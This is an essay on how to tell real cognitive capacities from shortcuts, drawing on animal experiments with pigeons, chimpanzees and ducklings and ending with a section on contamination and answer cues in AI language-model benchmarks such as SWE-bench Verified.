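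Errors can also help show why a subject failed. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative psychometrics*, recommend tasks that allow more than one kind of mistake. In their example, an experimenter repeatedly hides an object under cup A, then hides it under cup B in full view. A subject that still looks under A may be unable to stop repeating an old response. A third cup, C, is always empty, so a subject that looks there is probably just distracted. The parent could likewise add a third card that neither clock reading nor the long-hand rule would favour. A careless girl should choose the two wrong cards about equally often, while a girl who follows the long hand will keep choosing the wrong card that her rule favours.

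Balancing each feature separately can leave combinations of features unbalanced. The correct card could be red half the time and on the left half the time, and still always be either red on the left or blue on the right. To prevent a subject from relying on any combination, the tester has to use them all equally often. Five features with two values each make 32 combinations, more than the battery has problems, so the tester has to decide which combinations a subject is likely to use.

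In a 1997 experiment that Katz and colleagues describe, Wright showed pigeons a cartoon of an apple, a duck or some grapes, and they had to peck whichever of two other cartoons matched it. The three pictures make 12 possible displays. Wright divided these into two sets of six so that each picture filled each role as often in one set as in the other. He trained each bird on one set, then tested it on the other set and on cartoons it had never seen. A pigeon that had memorised whole displays should fail both tests. One that had learned separate rules, such as "after the duck, choose the duck", should pass with the other set but fail with new cartoons. A pigeon that had learned to match should pass both tests.

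Birds that had to peck the first picture 20 times before making a choice did as well with new cartoons as with old ones, while birds that pecked it once or not at all had memorised displays. Neither group fitted the explanation many researchers had given for two decades, that pigeons fail to transfer because they learn separate rules like the one about the duck.

### Learning the relation during the battery

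If the subject gets a reward for each correct answer, it can learn from one problem to the next even though no problem repeats. Suppose a girl guesses on the first 10 of 30 pairs, works out how clock hands work from the raisins she gets for correct answers, and gets 90% of the remaining 20 right. Her expected score is 23, about the same as that of a girl who could read clocks from the start and is right 77% of the time. The score would not mislead a parent who only wants to know whether the first girl can read clocks by the end of the test, but it would mislead a parent who wants to know whether she learned to read them at school.

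The tester can check for learning during the battery by comparing scores on early and late problems. The girl who learns along the way gets about 9.5 of the first 15 right and 13.5 of the last 15, while the other girl gets about 11.5 in each half. This comparison is weak for a single child, because a girl with steady accuracy would get at least four more right in the second half about 7% of the time by luck. With ten children in each group, the difference would be easy to see. The tester has to shuffle the problems for each child, because otherwise the later ones may be easier.

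This kind of learning makes some older evidence harder to interpret. In 1948 Nissen, Blum and Blum reported that four chimpanzees trained to match two objects could immediately match new ones. But during the transfer tests, the chimpanzees were rewarded only for correct matches. Oden, Thompson and Premack (1988), in *Spontaneous Transfer of Matching by Infant Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, point out that the animals might have begun with a narrow habit tied to the two training objects and broadened it as they were rewarded, much as Harlow's monkeys improved over successive problems.

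The tester can prevent this by withholding feedback or by rewarding every choice, as on probe trials. Rewarding every choice is safer in a balanced battery than with one repeated probe, because an animal that repeats its last choice of side or colour gets only about half the problems right.

In *Disentangling learning from knowing*, a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Van Horik and Lea (2017) ask whether animals' scores on cognitive test batteries depend on their ability to learn by association. They point out that animals and people may solve the problems in different ways. One way to separate what an animal already knows from what it learns during the test would be to give it a single trial with novel cues. The animal could not learn the answer from feedback, but it would have a 50% chance of passing a two-choice trial by guessing. The tester would therefore need either many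 animals or a single-trial battery, made up of many such trials with different cues.

### Infant chimpanzees that matched new things

Oden and colleagues rewarded every choice in their transfer tests. They had first trained four chimpanzees, 14 to 16 months old at the start, to match objects. A trainer handed the chimpanzee a steel measuring cup or a brass bolt lock, and the chimpanzee put it in a baking dish. The trainer then offered another cup and another lock. If the chimpanzee added the matching object to the dish, it got praise, tickling and a mouthful of fruit or yogurt. If it added the other object, the trainer replaced it with the right one. The chimpanzees needed between 642 and 1,002 trials to get at least 10 out of 12 right in a session.

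Each chimpanzee then had six sessions of 12 trials, with two new items in each session. Two sessions used toys and hardware, two used squares of fabric and two used pieces of food. The chimpanzee got food and praise whatever it chose, because earlier animals given no rewards had thrown tantrums or sulked. Each item was the correct match on half the trials, so an animal that kept choosing the same item, or the same side, would score 50%.

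The chimpanzees matched 85% of the objects and 84% of the fabrics, compared with 86.5% at the end of training. They matched only 68% of the foods, mainly because two of them, Liza and Opal, kept choosing the food they liked. The experimenters had tested the animals' preferences beforehand and tried to pair foods they liked equally. But the chimpanzees could eat the food they chose in those tests and had to give it up in the matching task, which may have brought out preferences the tests had missed. Because each food was correct half the time, these preferences lowered the scores towards chance and did not produce false passes.

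Each pair of items came up 12 times, so this was not a single-trial battery, but it included 24 first trials, six per animal. Oden and colleagues report that 77% of these were correct, though their counts for the individual animals add up to 19 of 24, or 79%. Four animals that were guessing would do that well only about once in 300 attempts. Whiskey and Liza were right on all six, Frieda on four and Opal on three. Frieda's and Opal's first trials alone would not distinguish them from guessers. Six trials are also too few to show that they could not match, because an animal that matches correctly 80% of the time would get four or fewer right about a third of the time.

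The later trials are also useful, because the rewards could not teach the chimpanzees which item matched. Accuracy was 81% in the first half of the sessions and 82% in the second, so there was no sign that they improved with practice. When a chimpanzee was rewarded for a wrong choice on the first trial of a session, it still chose correctly on 85% of the other trials, compared with 77% after a correct first choice, a difference that was not significant.

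The experimenters also guarded against cues from the trainers. Some trainers were unfamiliar to the animals and new to the research, and the scores did not depend on who ran the test. The chimpanzees then tried a harder task, matching a pair of identical objects to another identical pair rather than to a mismatched pair. They stayed at chance for 200 trials, and for 50 more in which the trainer deliberately looked at and pointed to the answer. Oden and colleagues argue that animals that made no use of open pointing were unlikely to have used subtle hints in the earlier test. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because a confused animal may ignore help on a task it doesn't understand and still pick up a small movement on one it does. Pfungst's method of keeping the answer from the questioner would have been a more direct check.

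This is good evidence that at least some infant chimpanzees can extend matching to new things after training with only two objects. It doesn't show how they represent a match. Oden and colleagues acknowledge that an animal could compare the items as same or different, or could simply choose the one that looks familiar because it has just handled an identical item. They tested how widely the chimpanzees could apply matching and left open which of these the chimpanzees were doing.

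### Same and different

Training with only two objects rarely works so well with monkeys. In one study that Oden and colleagues cite, only two of eight monkeys trained to match two stimuli met a modest standard (about 71% correct) in their first transfer session. Wright and Katz therefore asked how many training pictures each species would need. Their rhesus monkeys, capuchins and pigeons saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. The animal had to touch or peck the lower picture if the two pictures were the same and the rectangle if they were different.

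All the animals began with eight pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs. Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, report that monkeys and pigeons took about 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn this set. The experimenters then repeatedly doubled the number of pictures, up to 128 for monkeys and 1,024 for pigeons. Along the way, they gave transfer tests that each mixed 60 new pairs, shown once each, with 540 trials of familiar pictures. Each test was in effect a single-trial battery within ordinary training.

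After training with eight pictures, the monkeys and pigeons were right on 80 to 85% of training trials but scored 50% on new pairs, which is chance. Their training scores, though high over thousands of trials, did not show how they would do with new pictures. Transfer scores rose with the number of training pictures. Monkeys did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones once they had trained with 128, and pigeons once they had trained with 256.

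The improvement could have come from longer training or from repeated transfer tests. To check this, the experimenters kept a group of pigeons on the original eight pictures for just as long and gave them the same tests. These birds saw 420 new pairs over seven tests and never did better than chance. They did not learn the relation from the new pairs, though a faster learner might have. The equivalent check for monkeys used only one animal, which showed some transfer on its second and third tests and then fell back to chance on the fourth.

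Similarity to the training pictures is another possible explanation, since a set of 128 is more likely to contain a picture that resembles any given new one. Katz and colleagues report that transfer scores had little or no correlation with people's ratings of how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures. This evidence depends on monkeys and pigeons seeing roughly the same similarities as people do.

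Katz and colleagues accept an animal as having fully learned the concept only if it does as well with new pictures as with familiar ones. Partial transfer is ambiguous because an animal that scores 90% on familiar pictures and 70% on new ones might use the relation half the time and guess otherwise, or it might respond to similarity throughout. But equal scores are hard to establish. If one animal gets 80% of 60 new pairs right, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a real drop of several points could easily go unnoticed. A strict standard can also lead a tester to dismiss an animal that has learned the relation but is put off by unfamiliar pictures.

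In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), transfer rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training pictures, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain. These birds, which store thousands of pine seeds and find them months later, scored 66% on new pairs after training with eight pictures. Like the monkeys, they reached full transfer at 128. Wright and Kelly suspected that the birds' skill in storing food might explain these results, but magpies, which depend much less on stored food, did equally well.

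The figures of 128 and 256 for monkeys and pigeons depend on the training procedure. In matching tasks, pigeons that had to peck the first picture 20 times showed full transfer after training with only three pictures. The review *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* argues that with suitable procedures pigeons' transfer scores become indistinguishable from monkeys'. Pigeons may still need slightly more help, since monkeys in the comparison trained with two stimuli and touched the first one only once. The experiments show that both species can apply the relation to new pictures, but are less useful for ranking the species.

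Some animals need very little training. Martinho and Kacelnik let newly hatched ducklings follow a moving pair of objects for 25 minutes. The objects were identical for one group and different for the other. Half an hour later, the ducklings could follow either of two new pairs, one identical and one not, and they tended to follow the pair with the relation they had seen before. Wright and Kelly consider this far faster than any learning in their own experiments. They also ask whether such ducklings would later learn an ordinary same/different task more easily, or would favour whichever relation they had first followed.

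### What a battery costs

One answer per problem leaves a noisy record. If a girl misses the pair for twenty to seven, the parent cannot tell whether she misread the hands or briefly looked away. Repeating the pair would help settle this, but she could also learn the answer if she were rewarded with raisins. It is better to add different problems of the same kind, such as several pairs with the long hand in the left half of the dial, and compare groups of problems. Völter and colleagues say that some test batteries reveal little about differences between animals partly because each animal gets too few trials.

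New problems can also frighten or distract an animal. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, notes that pigeons tend to fear novelty and often match much worse at first when new stimuli appear. A low score may therefore reflect fear rather than failure to see the relation. Oden and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting the chimpanzees handle the test items beforehand, outside the matching task. The tester has to make both options equally familiar, or the animal can use familiarity as a cue. Katz and colleagues advise against pairing a new item with a training item for the same reason, because the animal may choose correctly just by recognising the old one.

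Zentall describes an experiment that avoids new stimuli. Pigeons learned either to match four colours or to choose the colour that did not match. In training, each sample colour always appeared with the same non-matching colour. In the test, the experimenters replaced one of the two options with a familiar colour that had never appeared with that sample. In both groups, accuracy dropped sharply when the matching colour was replaced and only slightly when the other one was. Zentall concludes that even the pigeons trained to avoid the match were looking for it. Using familiar colours removes the problem of fear, but the result supports a narrower claim, because a pigeon with four separate rules, such as "after red, avoid red", would show the same drop.

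Making the problems also takes work. The seven transfer tests for pigeons required 630 new pictures, each different from the others and from the training pictures. A computer can quickly produce 30 clock cards by changing the numbers in a template, but any flaw in the template will appear on every card. If the computer always draws the correct card with slightly thicker hands, a girl who notices can score 30 out of 30 by choosing the card with the thicker hands.

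## What variation in surface features cannot settle

A tester can balance every feature they think of, but the battery must still contain whatever determines the correct answer. On a clock card, that is the position of the hands, so if a girl gets 30 new cards right, some rule about the hands must produce all 30 answers. She may know that the hands stand for a time of day, or she may have learned which patterns go with which words, as someone might match flags to countries without knowing what a country is. New colours, sizes and lettering would not distinguish these possibilities, because both would produce the same answers.

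Some psychologists think this problem defeats a whole family of animal experiments.

### Seven chimpanzees and a rope

In *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue for the claim in their title with an experiment that had gone unpublished for years. Seven adult chimpanzees had 30 seconds to pull in a sliding block with food on its far end and a peg on its near end, using one of three tools. One was a hook, which they already knew well. Another was a rope tied into a loop, which the experimenter laid around the peg with the near part within reach. The last was an untied rope of the same length, also laid around the peg, with both ends near the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee had to hold both ends of this rope to get the food, because if it pulled only one, the other slid away around the peg and the food stayed where it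 was.

The chimpanzees had used hooks and ropes for years but had never seen these two rope arrangements. Each had 12 trials with each tool, and they got the food on every hook trial and every loop trial. The untied rope was harder:

| Trials with the untied rope | Chimpanzee ended up holding both ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 2 | 1 of 7 |
| 3 (one recording lost) | 3 of 6 |
| 4 to 6 | 16 of 21 |
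| 7 to 12 | 34 of 42 |

Most of the seven animals learned fast. Povinelli and Henley write that five had firmly mastered the skill after three trials, although in their trial-by-trial record two of those five later pulled a single end, Candy on trial 4 and Apollo on trial 5.

Over the same sessions, most of them also began to grab both lengths of the loop, although one was enough. They may have settled on one action, "grasp both lengths and pull", for anything that looked like two strands of rope. But pulling both lengths takes up the slack in a loop sooner, so the habit doesn't prove that they missed the difference.

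### The steps of the argument

Povinelli and Henley do not conclude that the fast learners understood how a rope passes on force, because they distinguish two kinds of reasoning. *First-order* reasoning uses relations that an animal can perceive, such as "pull one length and the block stays, pull both and it comes". It can be quite flexible. A chimpanzee that has learned to rake in a red apple with a thin stick will do the same with a green apple and a thicker stick. *Higher-order* reasoning uses ideas such as force, weight or belief, which nobody perceives directly and which apply to situations that look nothing alike.

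An animal that reasons about force must also perceive ropes, blocks and movements, because otherwise the idea would have nothing to apply to. But an animal can perceive these things without any idea of force. First-order reasoning is therefore necessary for success at the task. Povinelli and Henley add that it is also sufficient, since an animal that keeps track of what it sees and feels while pulling can learn to hold both ends. If so, nothing is left for higher-order reasoning to explain. They say the same would have been true if all seven animals had taken both ends on the first trial, because nearly twenty years of handling ropes, chains and sacks could have prepared them to do it.

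On this view, another variant has the same problem. The new task must resemble something the animal knows, or it won't know what to do, but must also differ enough that its earlier experience cannot supply the answer. Povinelli and Henley call this an "unprincipled titration", because no theory specifies how much difference is enough. They also distrust counts of trials. As Apollo pulls one end, he can watch the other end slide away, the rope leave the peg and the window close, and he may learn something from each. An animal recorded as solving a task on the fourth trial may therefore have learned a good deal by then.

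One of their reviewers suggested a test that an animal would face without any training. Orangutans in an earlier experiment had found a peanut at the bottom of a narrow tube and spat water into it until the peanut floated up. Their first spit came after nine minutes on average. Povinelli and Henley reply that the experimenters had made fingers, sticks and shaking useless, so spitting was one of the few things left to try. The ape may also have wanted to touch the peanut with the water, as it would with a stick, without expecting it to rise. (In a follow-up study, at least one chimpanzee solved the problem by urinating into the tube.)

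The argument depends on the word "sufficient". Higher-order reasoning depends on perception, but this shows only that perception is necessary, not that it is sufficient. A girl must see the digits to add two numbers, but seeing them doesn't give her the sum. Povinelli and Henley's main support for sufficiency is that nobody has shown a limit to what first-order reasoning can do. They ask their opponents to show one, or to name something that only higher-order reasoning can do.

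That demand is fair, but it leaves the first-order account compatible with a flawless first trial, slow learning and complete failure, so the account makes none of them especially probable. In terms of the likelihood ratio, "some perceptual rule or other" is a composite hypothesis. A clever critic can always write a rule afterwards that produces a given set of 30 answers, but this doesn't show that the subject had that rule beforehand. More varied problems require a broader rule, which fewer subjects are likely to have ready. Povinelli and Henley are right that variation can never exclude every perceptual rule, but it can still change the odds.

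Critics have called the first-order explanations ad hoc. Defenders reply that they make the same claim in advance about every test of this type. This answers the charge that they invent a new explanation for each result, but it also confirms how easily their account can be fitted to different results. When critics call the account less parsimonious, defenders reply that the higher-order account contains all the same first-order parts and adds one more. Heyes had already warned against using parsimony to settle the matter. Either side can claim to have the simpler account, and nobody has shown that simpler processes are more likely to govern the social behaviour of primates.

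Others say that the accumulation of positive results has made higher-order reasoning more plausible. Povinelli and Henley call this circular, because results that fit both accounts favour neither, however many there are. Their objection is good if one perceptual rule could have produced all the results, but weaker if each result needs a different rule.

### A perfect first trial

Heyes made a related point in 1998 about the begging experiments, in which chimpanzees chose between two trainers. She imagined that the animals had chosen perfectly from the first trial, preferring open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one. A chimpanzee that knew which person could see it would choose this way, but so would one that tended to beg from people whose eyes are visible, whether it was born with that tendency or had picked it up from its keepers.

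The two accounts differ over what the animal knows, not when it learned it, which limits what a single-trial battery can show. If a girl answers each problem once and gets no feedback, the parent can rule out that she learned the answers during the test, but not that she already had a rule that covers them.

Heyes granted that the mental and non-mental accounts might predict the same behaviour in every situation, but thought it premature to conclude that they do when so few experiments had seriously tried to separate them.

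### Combining tests that fail in different ways

Her main remedy was triangulation, in which the tester combines tests that have different simple rival explanations.

Some invented figures show why this helps. Suppose a subject with the capacity passes each of two tests with probability 0.9. Among subjects without it, 30% have a habit that always passes the first test, and the rest always fail. A pass on the first test is then 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely with the capacity as without it. If the second test needs a separate habit, which 30% of these subjects have independently of the first, passing both tests is 0.81/0.09 = 9 times as likely with the capacity. But if one habit passes both tests, the ratio is only 0.81/0.3 = 2.7, so the second test adds no evidence for the capacity.

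Variety alone doesn't provide this independence. Heyes imagines three animals that observers have seen stealing food. One grooms its victim and grabs the food when the victim lies back. Another presents sexually to a male and grabs the food when he is aroused. The third throws something and grabs the food when the owner gives chase. Each animal may have learned one trick that happened to get it food, even though all three look like deliberate deceivers. The observers have three weak reports about three animals. The case for deliberate deception would be stronger if one animal that had learned the first trick then used the other two without having to learn each separately.

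The philosopher Elliott Sober proposed combining two tasks, one involving sight and the other hearing. With a person nearby, a chimpanzee would reach for food through either an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and later through either a silent or a noisy trapdoor. If it learned to prefer the opaque tunnel because the person could not see its hand, it should also prefer the silent trapdoor. Povinelli and Henley object that the tasks share a visible feature, since the person turns round and takes the food away in both. Sober conceded that the tasks might not be different enough, but still hoped the format would be useful.

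The objection is weaker than it looks. A chimpanzee cannot use what the person does afterwards to choose the safer trapdoor. It would also have to know that noises make people turn round. Any captive chimpanzee has had plenty of chances to learn this, so the disagreement is partly about the animals' histories, which an experimenter could record or control.

### The goggles test

Heyes also proposed a cue that an animal could interpret only from its own experience. A chimpanzee first learns to put on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. For half the animals the red pair is opaque and the blue pair see-through, and for the other half it is the reverse. None of these animals ever sees anyone else wearing the goggles. The two pairs differ on the outside only in the colour of their rims. The experimenter checks this by trying to train other chimpanzees to tell opaque from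 see-through goggles with rims of the same colour, which should be impossible.

The chimpanzee then learns to follow the adviser who was present when someone hid the food. On occasional probe trials, both advisers stay in the room during the hiding and wear goggles, one pair of each kind. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the adviser in the see-through pair. From where it sits, the two advisers differ only in the colour of their goggle rims, so it cannot choose by whose eyes are visible or who has a clear line to the food.

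In a commentary on Heyes's article, Csibra called the test both too strong and too weak. He thought it too strong because the chimpanzee must think about its own experience in mental terms, recognise that the adviser is in the same position, and apply what it knows about itself to the adviser. An animal might be good at judging what others see and believe yet never apply those ideas to itself. It would fail, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it lacked them. Csibra suggested letting the animals learn about the goggles by watching people wear them. This would make a failure easier to interpret, but it would also let the animals form a rule from the behaviour they saw, which the goggles were meant to prevent.

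Csibra thought the test too weak because the chimpanzee could pass by treating seeing as a physical relation, like the one between a camera and whatever is in front of it. The chimpanzee would know that people who have had this relation to the food point to the right place, without supposing that they know or believe anything. To test whether chimpanzees understand belief, Csibra recommended adapting the false-belief tests that three philosophers had proposed in 1978 and that psychologists had since used with children. In these tests, someone has an outdated belief about where an object is, and the subject has to anticipate what that person will do.

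### What happened when researchers ran it

*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes two earlier attempts, which gave mixed results. Vonk and Povinelli used buckets with opaque or see-through visors, and their chimpanzees did not pass. Meltzoff and Brooks let some 18-month-old infants try a blindfold that blocked their view and others try a trick version that they could see through. When an adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards one of two objects, the infants who had tried the trick version followed her gaze more often.

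Karg and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. An experimenter held a square mask on a handle between the chimpanzee and pieces of fruit or toys for eight minutes, so that the animal could learn whether it could see through the mask. Each chimpanzee did this with a see-through mask and an opaque one, on different days. The experimenter then held the mask to her own face and turned towards a toy on the left or right. She always used an opaque mask in these trials, whichever kind the chimpanzee had experienced, so that differences in what she could see would not affect her behaviour and give the chimpanzee a cue.

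The animals looked at the correct side on about 60% of trials after either experience, so there was no sign that it mattered. For comparison with the infants, Karg and colleagues also scored only the first four trials of the first day. A correct first look counted 1, an incorrect one −1 and no look 0, which gives totals between −4 and 4:

| Subjects | After an opaque mask or blindfold | After a see-through one | Difference |
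|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| Chimpanzees | 1.00 | 1.69 | 0.69 |

The chimpanzees' difference is not significant, but it is three quarters the size of the infants'. Judging by the spread of the scores, a sample of this size had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference as large as the infants'. The comparison over all the trials, in which each animal served as its own control, is better evidence that the chimpanzees failed.

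Even so, the chimpanzees may have failed for some reason other than not understanding what others can see. In another study, chimpanzees followed a person's gaze on about 60% of trials when the person looked through a window and about 30% when the person faced an opaque barrier. The sanctuary chimpanzees treated both masks like the window. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze takes a chimpanzee so little effort that it may do so automatically, without working out what the other individual can see.

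In their second experiment, working out what the experimenter could see would help the chimpanzee get food. The experimenter first established herself as a competitor by taking away food that the chimpanzee was trying to get. Then she sat between two boxes of food, and the chimpanzee could steal from one. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a screen that the chimpanzee had been able to see through when the box was open but not once it was closed, though the experimenter still could. Both closed boxes therefore looked opaque to the chimpanzee, and it had to rely on memory to know which would hide its hand. Eighteen chimpanzees reached this stage, nearly all from the first experiment, and they successfully used their experience to choose where to steal.

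This is evidence that the gaze task had underestimated the chimpanzees, but there are other explanations. A chimpanzee may avoid a box it remembers as see-through because food in plain view has tended to disappear, without thinking about what the person sees. The control without a competitor gave a choice between the opaque box and a transparent one, so it could not reveal a dislike of the screen itself. This time the experimenter could also see the hand under one lid but not the other, so the experiment lacked the protection against unintended cues that the opaque masks had provided.

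A later experiment combined the goggles with a false-belief test, much as Csibra had recommended. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019), apes first learned that a new barrier was either see-through or opaque at close range. They all then watched the same video while a camera tracked their eyes. A man saw an object go into one hiding place and then moved behind the barrier. While he was there, the object was moved to a second place and then taken away. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look in anticipation at the place where the man had last seen the object. Apes that had learned it was see-through did not, which makes sense if they thought he had watched the object leave.

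The two groups saw identical behaviour on the screen, so a rule about the man's movements alone cannot explain why they differed, but a rule that includes the barrier can. An ape might expect people to search where they last had a clear line to an object, and use its own experience only to judge whether the barrier blocks such lines. This explanation adds a memory for the last clear view to Csibra's camera. However, the ape would need a rule that holds for an unfamiliar barrier and predicts where a mistaken person will search, which is already much of what people mean by understanding seeing.

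### A rule that covers every case

This suggests a different reply to Povinelli and Henley. If a rule gives the right answer in every case, however much the tester varies the surface, perhaps having the rule is having the capacity. A pigeon that matches new pictures as well as familiar ones is choosing by sameness, and it is hard to say what else the tester was looking for. Similarly, a girl who can pick out any of the 720 times a dial can show to the minute, on any design of clock, can read a clock in the ordinary sense, even if she uses a rule about angles.

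Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, accepts that animals act as if they had ideas such as weight and force. But he argues that researchers go wrong when they move from this description of behavior to a claim about which mental representations cause it. He doesn't think generality justifies that move, because he already credits first-order reasoning with considerable generality. A chimpanzee that has learned to crack pecans, he notes, is not at a loss when it meets a walnut.

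The reply is most convincing when the target capacity is itself a way of choosing, such as choosing by "same", and less convincing when the capacity is also supposed to support other abilities. A girl who knows that the hands show the time of day should also be able to say whether the four o'clock bus has gone, or how long it is until supper, whereas a girl who has only matched clock faces to words could not. The parent can test this by posing a different kind of problem, rather than by showing more cards. But Povinelli could repeat the objection, since each new question would have its own observable cues and correct responses.

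Povinelli and Henley go too far when they warn that denying the difference between the two kinds of reasoning makes animal experiments pointless. They say we could then just ask people to describe what an animal does and credit the animal with whatever ideas appear in the description. But someone who doubts the distinction would still need experiments to find out which relations an animal responds to. A human description would not have told van Horik and Emery whether their parrots were comparing a tray with its gap or just picking the tray they could see completely.

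### Failing with the capacity

A subject may also have the capacity and fail the test. The dogs that seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects are the clearest example, because researchers found out what had gone wrong. In a later study cited by Voudouris and colleagues, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) used a container to move objects in plain view of the dogs. The container still made the dogs do worse. Tracking a visible object doesn't require understanding that hidden things continue to exist, so the container itself must have been causing trouble.

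The same kind of check is possible for inattention. Suppose a girl gets 14 of 20 clock cards right, one short of the pass mark. The parent suspects that her mind was wandering, so he uses 20 similar cards and asks only for the red one. She gets 16. If she attends on a share d of the trials, answers those with accuracy a and guesses on the rest, then

score = da + (1 − d)/2

If she always picks the red card when she is attending, her score of 80% gives d = 0.6. Using this value and her 70% score in the equation for the clock cards gives a = 0.83, so she may read clocks fairly well when she is looking at them. This is only a rough estimate because there were so few trials, and it assumes that she attends to clocks as well as she does to colours.

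The hook trials in the rope experiment had a similar purpose, since an ape that had lost interest would have failed them too. The hook trials stopped halfway through, but the loop trials continued, and the chimpanzees never failed one. Lack of interest is therefore a poor explanation for Megan's failures on seven of her 12 trials with the untied rope.

On six trials with the untied rope, she began by taking both ends, but she never took both lengths of the loop, where one was enough. She was the only animal that consistently treated the two arrangements differently in this way. On two of the six trials she let go of one end and lost the food. She is one animal, picked out after the fact, so her record proves little. But it would be rash to conclude from her low score that she understood less about the ropes than the animals that always grabbed both.

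The subjects' living conditions can matter as much as the apparatus. The seven chimpanzees had grown up together in captivity, and Povinelli's earlier, much-discussed book about them concluded that chimpanzees may not reason about unobservable causes at all. Boesch (2020), in *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition*, objects that such unusual living conditions rule out any conclusion about the species, because an animal's surroundings and practice can greatly change its abilities. This objection is relevant to the book's conclusion but not to the argument about ropes, which would apply equally to a wild chimpanzee that solved every task immediately.

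Computers can also fail for incidental reasons. Voudouris and colleagues cite language models that did badly at arithmetic with large numbers. These models receive text in chunks of several characters, not digit by digit, and the chunks may split a number in awkward places. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' scores rose a great deal.

### Which disputes more data could settle

Many of the disagreements about the ape tests are ordinary empirical questions. An experimenter could test whether the chimpanzees had only learned to grab both lengths and pull by offering two blocks at once, one with a rope around its peg and one with the same rope lying in front of it. An ape that only grabs and pulls should choose either block, while one that has noticed what the rope must do should choose the first. An experimenter could test whether chimpanzees just dislike the screen lid by repeating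 the choice with nobody sitting between the boxes. Better records of an ape's history could show whether it arrived with a useful rule about noises or lines of sight.

However, no result from the two blocks would satisfy Povinelli and Henley. They could still say that the apes had responded to the sight of a rope behind a peg, even if every ape chose the rope around the peg on its first trial. The experiment would narrow down which relation the apes use, but leave open whether they also have an idea of force.

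Part of the remaining dispute is about words. Csibra counts seeing as a mental concept only if it links a mind to something known, while someone else may accept a reliable grasp of who has a clear view. The two could agree on everything an ape will do and still disagree about whether it understands seeing. Baum, another commentator on Heyes, thinks the question is misguided and compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee has a soul. He argues that people in our culture learn to talk about minds when they notice certain behaviour, and that an experiment can show only which behaviour prompts them to talk this way about a chimpanzee. Heyes disagrees because she takes mental states to be real causes of behaviour. Another trial with goggles would not change either of their minds.

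Povinelli and Henley propose a way to make part of this dispute empirical: psychologists would pause tests of higher-order reasoning in animals and study adult humans, who certainly have it. Researchers would prompt people to think about force or belief during simple tasks that don't require these ideas, and measure whether their speed or accuracy changed. If either changed consistently, experimenters would know what to look for in an ape.

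## Finding shortcuts in AI question benchmarks

A benchmark for AI models is usually a fixed list of questions with an answer key. The tester puts each question to a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, and reports the share of answers that match the key. The model gets no reward or feedback during the test, so it can't use win-stay, lose-shift, and the benchmark looks like a single-trial battery.

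The model learned from an enormous amount of text before the test began, and it may have learned shortcuts from that text. People who write hundreds of questions fall into habits, such as making the correct option longer than the others, and a model trained on similar questions can learn to use those habits to choose answers. The training text may also contain the test questions and their answers.

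### A question seen in training is a second trial

Suppose the parent buys a boxed set of 30 clock cards and shows each card once. The girl has been playing all summer with her grandmother's copy of the same set, which has the answers printed on the back. The parent thinks these are 30 first trials, but the girl has seen every card before.

If she remembers the answers to 70% of the cards and guesses between two options on the rest, she scores 85%, the same as the careless clock reader. We can't tell the two apart from the trial-by-trial record, because all the learning happened before the record began.

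A model can also piece together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data, without having seen the exact question. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* calls this "approximate retrieval," a term it borrows from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault and writes a repair, and a computer runs tests on the repaired code. The projects are public, so the original repairs can easily end up in training data. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing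 on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% rate doesn't carry over to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones that models often failed. On problems with faulty tests, a model that remembers the original repair may score higher than one that works out its own correct repair, because it can reproduce details that the tests happen to require. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

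Answer keys can be wrong in softer subjects too. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people answer 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. On average, the answers agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a task that involved telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. The participants moved sliders instead of picking an option, so the exact figures depend on how the researchers converted the ratings. Still, a model that scored 95% on that task would more probably have learned the habits of whoever wrote the key than an ordinary human sense of what is supportive.

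### Four checks and what each can catch

To look for such shortcuts, a tester can remove the part of the question that should be needed to answer it, change details that should make no difference, change one detail so that a different answer becomes correct, or write new questions after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The table gives the expected scores of four imaginary subjects on questions with two options. The last subject follows a cue in the wording of the options that points to the right one 80% of the time.

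| Subject | Original questions | Question removed, options left | Irrelevant details changed | Right answer flipped | New questions, same writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capacity, right 85% of the time | 85% | 50% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Remembers questions by their exact wording | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Remembers questions and recognises them after small changes | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
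| Follows a cue in the options | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

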